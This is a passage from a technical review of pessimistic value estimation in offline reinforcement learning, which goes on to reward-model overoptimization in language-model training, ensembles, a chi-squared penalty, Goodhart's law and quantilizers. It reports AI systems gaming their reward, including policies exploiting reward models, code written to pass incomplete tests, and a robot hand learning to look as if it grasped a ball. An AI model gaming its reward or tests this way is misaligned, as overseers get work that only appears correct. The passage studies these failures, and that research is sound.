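On nine walking datasets, TD3+BC did best with a critic weight of 3, close to the original 2.5. At the tested weights above 3 and up to 20, its average score fell to 42, while the chain averaged 80. Most of this difference arises because the four actors divide the total weight equally, so the first one gets only a quarter of it and stays closer to the data. The first actor alone scored about 71, and the other three added 9 points. Tightly constraining the actions in the critic's targets therefore seems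 to matter more than tightly constraining the final policy.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

An agent can score well on a benchmark without accurate values or even correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods, including CQL and IQL. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards kept the robot upright and outperformed the behavior policy. In a few cases they also outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

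Their explanation is that a pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar states whatever the rewards are. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the method assumes the worst reward everywhere outside the data. Leaving the data is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If good hopping earns a negated reward of −0.5 per step, staying upright is worth −50, so the agent prefers to stay upright. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so in most Hopper datasets the longest episodes also have the highest returns. An agent that only tries to stay within such data will therefore hop well.

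For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that ended episodes from the Hopper and Walker2d data. A recorded ending has a future value of 0, which is higher than the negative value, such as −50, of continuing under negated rewards.

They proved a more general version of this argument. If the data cover an optimal policy, a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes the reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long run. If all the policies that stay within the data are good, the resulting policy is good whatever reward the method receives.

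The failures fit this explanation. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways to stay upright, some of them poor, and agents generally needed the true rewards to choose among them. Methods proven to be pessimistic were the most robust to wrong rewards, while IQL and CQL were less consistent.

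A good score on Hopper's medium data is therefore weak evidence that a critic's values are accurate. Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as a control, and they measure a dataset's bias by

best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with wrong rewards).

If the best score is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst wrong-reward score is 80 and 1.25 when it is 20. For the expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2d, the estimated bias was infinite because wrong rewards did no harm. Comparisons of methods by their total over all the walking datasets include these cases, so HalfCheetah's medium data and direct comparisons of predicted and actual returns are better tests.

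The results also complicate the advice to collect diverse data. Diverse data help an agent with correct rewards find a better policy, but they remove the protection against wrong rewards. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also be harmful if the data favor behavior the user does not want.

### Extracting a policy from the values

A critic with accurate values is useful only if the policy learns from them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. If more data for the policy raises the score and more data for the critic does not, the policy is the bottleneck. They made 15,488 training runs with three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy:

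- Weighted imitation copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values, as IQL does.
- The gradient method shifts the policy's actions toward higher values and adds an imitation term, as TD3+BC does.
- Sampling draws several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest value.

Here are some of the average scores with IQL's values, which are comparable only within a row:

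| Task | Weighted imitation | Gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large AntMaze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Manipulation from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method did about as well as weighted imitation or better in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted imitation can't go beyond the range of the recorded actions. It can also depend on very few transitions, because one with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². IQL's published scores come from weighted imitation, so they may understate how good its value estimates are.

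Park and colleagues then compared the policies' actions with those of an expert. In many tasks, further training in the environment reduced the policies' errors on the states they visited themselves but hardly changed their errors on the dataset's states. This suggests that the policies had already learned most of what they could about familiar states from offline training, and that unfamiliar states were the main problem.

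One remedy they tested is almost the reverse of pessimism. While the agent is acting, the program shifts each action a little further toward higher estimated values:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a).

This improved scores on many of the eight tasks in the study. But all three value-learning methods avoid estimates for unfamiliar actions, and all three policy-extraction methods keep the policy near the data. The experiments show what limits performance once overestimation is under control, so they don't establish whether that control is necessary. In the large AntMaze, where rewards are sparse and routes are long, the choice of value-learning method mattered more.

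### A billion transitions

More data helped surprisingly little on hard tasks, even though it should improve both values and policies. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. They gave the agents exact states instead of images and removed test goals that might require unfamiliar behavior. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, in which a robot arm had to move eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than the original, did not solve the problem either.

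They suspected that errors accumulate over long sequences of bootstrapped updates, and tested this on a combination lock, a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered the states and actions evenly, so there were no unfamiliar actions to penalize. With 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through roughly 4,096 one-step updates but only 64 updates of 64 steps each.

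Both versions of DQN fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the correct ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions cannot correct this kind of error.

Multi-step targets improved results on several of the four tasks. Park and colleagues also proposed SHARSA, which learns the behavior policy's values over segments of several steps. An imitation model suggests subgoals, SHARSA picks the one with the highest value, and a second imitation policy tries to reach it. SHARSA again performs a single round of improvement. It and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but they did not master them.

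Longer targets can undervalue an action by including rewards from poor actions that followed it in the data. Suppose an action leads to a state where the best next action earns 10, but every episode containing the first action continues with one that earns 0. A one-step target can use the 10 if another episode recorded the better action in that state, but a two-step target contains only the 0. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume nearly optimal behavior within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in a deterministic problem with unlimited data.

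### Errors at the end of short simulations

Model-based methods such as MOPO penalize simulated rewards where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. If model errors were the real problem, a perfect model would make the penalty unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduces all such penalties to zero. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot. MOBILE is a recent method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the alternative they proposed:

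| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

MOBILE failed because its simulations last only a few steps, a limit meant to keep model errors small. If every simulation starts at position 0 on a line and moves at most one unit per step, a five-step simulation can reach position 5 only at its last step. MOBILE then uses the value of position 5 in bootstrap targets but never updates it, because no simulated action starts there. If the critic overestimates that value, the agent learns to move toward position 5.

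In a small test problem, giving the critic correct values at 0.4% of the states prevented the failure. RAVL uses the lowest of several critics' value estimates, which differ most at such states. The older penalties on model uncertainty apparently worked by accident, because these states are common far from the data, where a model also tends to be uncertain. The experiment therefore undermines the usual reason for those penalties but supports pessimism about values.

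### A Bayesian alternative

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) made the simulations longer instead. As with the multi-step targets that Thrun and Schwartz recommended, each added reward reduces the weight on the critic's estimate. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512, so an overestimate at the end of a long simulation has little effect on the target.

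Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the dataset and treats each as a possible version of the environment. It picks one at random for each simulation and trains a policy to do well on average. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during use which version it is in.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that chooses between two options 100 times. The dataset shows that the first option succeeds half the time and contains nothing about the second. Under a strong penalty, the agent takes the first option every time and averages 50 successes. Suppose another agent tries the second option ten times and then settles on the better one. It averages 90 successes if the second option succeeds 90% of the time, and 46 if it succeeds only 10% of the time. Trying the second option therefore risks losing 4 successes on average for a possible gain of 40, provided that a few failures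 are acceptable.

Model errors build up over long simulations, and NEUBAY limits this buildup in two main ways. It ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalizes the network's internal features, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. The stopping threshold strongly affects performance. On D4RL's walking tasks, lowering it to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data shortened the simulations and cut the average score from 80 to 23, with severe overestimation.

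Overall, NEUBAY came close to the best pessimistic methods at walking but not on the other benchmarks. For the last two rows, the comparison includes only model-based methods:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking | 80 | 84 |
| NeoRL walking | 65 | 73 |
| Robotic hand | 21 | 28 |
| AntMaze | 29 | 65 |

It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

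Adding a small uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score on walking tasks, while a large one lowered it from 80 to 57. The effect varied widely between datasets. The right penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54 to 106, but on AntMaze even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43 to 5 on the four tasks where NEUBAY made any progress.

NEUBAY is also more cautious than its name ("neutral Bayesian") suggests. Its stopping rule keeps simulations in regions where the models agree, and Ni and colleagues describe training on a large share of real data as a softened form of regularization. They suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

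### Choosing the penalty without online tests

Someone with only a dataset would not know which Hopper penalty to use. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which they note is common practice.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measured how much methods depend on such tests. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then repeatedly took eight of these policies, let a selection algorithm run a limited number of test episodes, and recorded the true average score of the policy it chose. Published results usually correspond to selection with an unlimited number of test episodes.

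No method was consistently best. ReBRAC was best for at least one number of test episodes on five of nine datasets, and IQL on four. The model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO did not beat plain imitation on any dataset outside the walking tasks, with any number of test episodes. Their developers had tested them only on walking robots.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies had a lower average score but occasionally did extremely well. Suppose one policy always scores 90, while four others average 70 but score 100 in one episode out of five. After one episode each, there is a 59% chance that one of the four has the highest score. The optimizer's curse therefore also affects the choice between finished policies.

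A programmer can instead estimate each policy's return from the dataset, but the usual estimators have their own settings, which researchers have often tuned online. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TOReL, which tunes offline methods without online tests. TOReL found settings with high returns across different algorithms and datasets, and an online selection algorithm needed many interactions with the environment to match it when tuning ReBRAC.

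The experiments on one-step improvement, wrong rewards, long horizons and Bayesian learning all took place in simulation, where a bad policy does no harm. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses a more practical problem, bus holding, in which buses wait at stops to keep the gaps between them even. Its method learns from records of buses that ran without holding. The researchers chose the method's settings by training policies with different settings and comparing the critics' average values at the end of training. The first four policies in the comparison kept the gaps more regular than a version trained online, at given limits on waiting time.

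That rule is simple but risky if the critics differ in how much they overestimate. If two policies would earn 100 and 80, but their critics predict 90 and 130, the rule picks the worse one. The rule can also reject a more pessimistic setting simply because that setting lowers the critic's predictions.

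## 2021 onward: pessimism applied to learned reward models and design objectives

Offline Q-learning fits a function to data and then searches for the actions that maximize it. Other programs do the same with different functions, for example to find a brighter fluorescent protein using a model of past measurements, or to train a chatbot to give answers that score highly under a model of human preferences. In each case the search favors inputs whose value the model overestimates, and researchers have tried similar remedies.

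### Designs that exploit their model

Offline model-based optimization uses a dataset of designs x and their measured values y to propose a better design without new measurements. The simplest method trains a network f(x) to predict the values, then changes a known design step by step to raise the prediction. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out that valid designs often fill only a thin region of all possible inputs. The search easily leaves this region, and outside it the data doesn't prevent f from predicting values that are far too high.

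Their remedy, conservative objective models (COMs), uses CQL's loss with f in place of the action values and the measurement y in place of the bootstrap target. Because y is measured, errors cannot spread from one target to the next. During training, the program takes 50 gradient-ascent steps on f from recorded designs, then lowers f at the designs it reaches and raises f at the recorded ones. After training, it again takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it stays roughly within the distance from the recorded designs over which training has corrected f.

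Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty weight, f does not overestimate the true value on average across the designs that the search finds. The proof requires that f be a very wide network and that the true values not change too sharply. The result concerns an average, so f may still overrate the one design that the program finally picks.

Conservative objective models (COMs) were tested on seven design tasks, including proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one. COMs had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on a single ordinary model, 0.829 for gradient ascent on the minimum of several models, and 0.852 for gradient ascent on their mean. On the four-legged robot task, the best recorded design scored 0.565, but the single ordinary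 model produced designs that scored only 0.293, and the minimum of several models produced designs that scored 0.479.

COMs had no clear advantage on the three protein and DNA tasks, where gradient ascent on an ordinary model did about as well. The largest gain came from choosing 5,126 weights for a network that controls Hopper, with only 3,200 training examples. The evaluation scored the best of 128 proposals, which suits a laboratory that can make and measure them all but is weaker evidence that a single proposal can be trusted.

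### Over-optimizing a reward model

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model so that its answers score higher. In Q-learning terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. There is no next state and so no bootstrapping, but the policy still maximizes a learned function.

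Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, then trained the policy on a proxy's scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which they called overoptimization.

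The gold score's gain closely followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current and initial policies, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The peak comes at a KL divergence of 55, with a gain of 0.74, and at 403 the gain is gone. Lowering β to 0.08 moves the peak to 245 and raises it to 1.25. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

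Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the results of such methods, with another language model judging the answers. A quadratic function of d fits about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

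### Selecting noise and leaving familiar ground

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes them. Two of the four correspond closely to the errors in Q-learning.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. It corresponds to the roulette experiment, where Q-learning had plenty of data on every bet and still selected positive errors. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normal, each point of proxy score raises the expected true reward only by Smith and Winkler's shrinkage factor. If the reward and the noise have equal variances,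 a proxy gain of 4 brings an expected true gain of 2. The expected true reward still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a region where the correlation between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always be better in a reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The offline RL counterparts are the upward move from S3, which the dataset never records, and Hopper's failure on data from another agent. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the β term, but they infer this from the curve's shape and did not separate the mechanisms experimentally.

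A decline can occur even on familiar inputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough, further optimization can be useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that may depend on the goal.

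Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms have no close match in the Q-learning experiments. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

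New labels help most with the extremal kind, much as new experience helps an online Q-learning agent. If developers split training into k rounds and collect new comparisons before each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 0.74 to 1.76. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

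### The KL penalty as a behavior constraint

The standard safeguard is to maximize

E[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model before reinforcement learning. This is a behavior constraint of the kind that BEAR's developers tested on walking robots, with π_ref in place of the behavior policy. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ).

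However, the answers that people compared often did not come from π_ref. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty then does not address the difference between the policy's answers and the reward model's training data. A policy can stay close to π_ref and still give answers of a kind that is rare in that data.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that the penalty alone prevented over-optimization only at a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

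### Ensembles and their shared errors

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and tried three ways to combine their scores. Suppose four models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. Taking the mean gives 2, so the policy can still exploit the fifth model. Taking the minimum gives 1. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, so a multiple of 0.5 gives 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

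They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed 25% of its labels to simulate disagreement among people. During reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule both reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimization with no notable loss of performance. A single model needed a weight 20 times as large.

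Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models disagreed much more about answers from a policy trained to maximize the reward from one of them. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble from five different pretraining runs worked better than one from a single run.

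Even the more varied ensembles did not stop every exploit. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. All the reward models made similar errors, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the exploits. SAC-N's critics had the same weakness on Hopper.

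Taking the minimum across reward models has another problem. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two models can agree on every choice while one scores all answers to a prompt 10 points higher. The minimum would then always come from the other model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the scores near zero. They still found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

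Five reward models need far more computation than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three output layers that did about as well as three separate models, after one pass through the data instead of three. But the gold model in that test was a larger version of the same language model, so errors common to that family might not have shown up. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), in a comparison done elsewhere, giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better than using separate output layers. Other recent reward models send each answer to a few specialized subnetworks, which generally makes scoring slower.

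### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it does not track how unreliable the reward model becomes. Let e be the reward model's error, and ε its root-mean-square size on answers from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on answers from π is at most

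√C × ε, where C = E_π[π/π_ref].

C is one plus the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in CQL's implicit behavior constraint. If a policy always gives an answer that π_ref gives once in 200 times, C is 200, and the average error can be as large as 0.71 even when ε is 0.05. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is only 5.3.

One of their examples has four possible answers to a single prompt. With 100 comparisons, it looks like this:

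| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The two rare answers are both missing from the comparisons about 13% of the time. The true and learned rewards then fit the data equally well, and the program may pick the wrong rewards. With a KL penalty and λ = 0.1, the policy gives the rare bad answer 60% of the time and earns 0.20, less than π_ref's 0.255. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight (half the usual chi-squared divergence, times λ) lowers the probability of the bad answer to 3% and raises the policy's earnings to 0.47.

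Using the same λ exaggerates the difference, since the second policy has two penalties. A policy with only the KL penalty would earn 0.42 at its best setting, about 0.22. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no setting of the KL penalty works well.

Their algorithm, χPO, applies both penalties through a one-line change to DPO. They prove a single-policy guarantee for it, like the one Rashidinejad and colleagues obtained for lower confidence bounds. The guarantee requires that preferences follow the formula above and that the available policies include the right one. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, which is about 22,000 for R = 5. If preferences can be circular, with people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, no algorithm can offer the same kind of guarantee in general.

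In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. These are the percentages of comparisons it won:

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
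| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The methods were practically equal at the standard setting in the first row. A weak penalty or long training harmed χPO much less, which matters when a developer cannot test many settings, but four passes at the larger weight still lowered its result.

### How much optimization the data support

The size of the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how. In their model, answers have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ. Using M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

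σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of N normal values averages at most σ√(2 log N). If p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

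They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two are too close to tell apart, but the evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the two larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, which could reach answers that the fixed model would almost never give. The theory also treats answers outside the data as average, so it predicts that the gain levels off, not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

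For mathematics problems with known answers, or code with automatic tests, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer. Some then drop the KL penalty, which is less needed here because the check remains just as accurate when the policy moves far from π_ref. If the tests are incomplete, however, the policy can learn to write faulty code that passes them.

### Quantilizers and the pessimistic agent

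Researchers in AI safety had proposed limits on optimization before these experiments. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, announced Jessica Taylor's quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions of some base policy by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. The announcement's example of the danger of unlimited optimization is a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

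A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as its base policy, so it can raise the expected amount of any hidden harm by at most the same factor. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million choices and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. In offline learning terms, the coverage coefficient is at most 1/q, and the KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q), which is 4.6 when q is 1%.

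The guarantee holds only if the base policy is already fairly safe and hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose two equally likely actions have hidden effects of +100 and −100. The base policy looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer that selects the second action loses 100. The factors also multiply over separate choices, so with q = 10%, ten choices in a row could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

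The agent in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is closer to pessimistic value estimation. It evaluates each option by the worst case among the world models it still considers plausible, and it can defer to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. With high probability, it also avoids causing unprecedented kinds of events, without anyone having to define which events are bad.

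An agent this cautious would presumably avoid unprecedented good events too. Cohen and Hutter could make it computable in practice only for very simple sets of models. Unlike many results in offline learning, their proof does not assume a finite set of states, but it is much further from a usable algorithm.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

Pessimism lowers a score where data are scarce or model estimates differ, so it does not correct an error that runs through all the data. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 70% of comparisons, a reward model that fits these choices scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher. With more comparisons, that estimate becomes more precise and every member of an ensemble gives about the same value, so a penalty for uncertainty shrinks toward zero.

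Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between labels and human intentions, since their gold model is correct by definition. As an example of such a mismatch, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Coste and colleagues' test has the same limitation because its label errors are random and so average out as data accumulate, unlike systematic errors. In Huang and colleagues' bound, ε shrinks with more data only because the labels come from the true reward.

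Offline Q-learning usually avoids this difficulty by treating the recorded rewards as correct, so the only error is in estimating future rewards. When Li and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong rewards, pessimistic agents still did well on datasets where nearly all the recorded behavior was good. A KL penalty can protect a language model in the same way if π_ref already behaves well, because it limits how much the policy learns from the reward model. It also limits this learning where the reward model is right.
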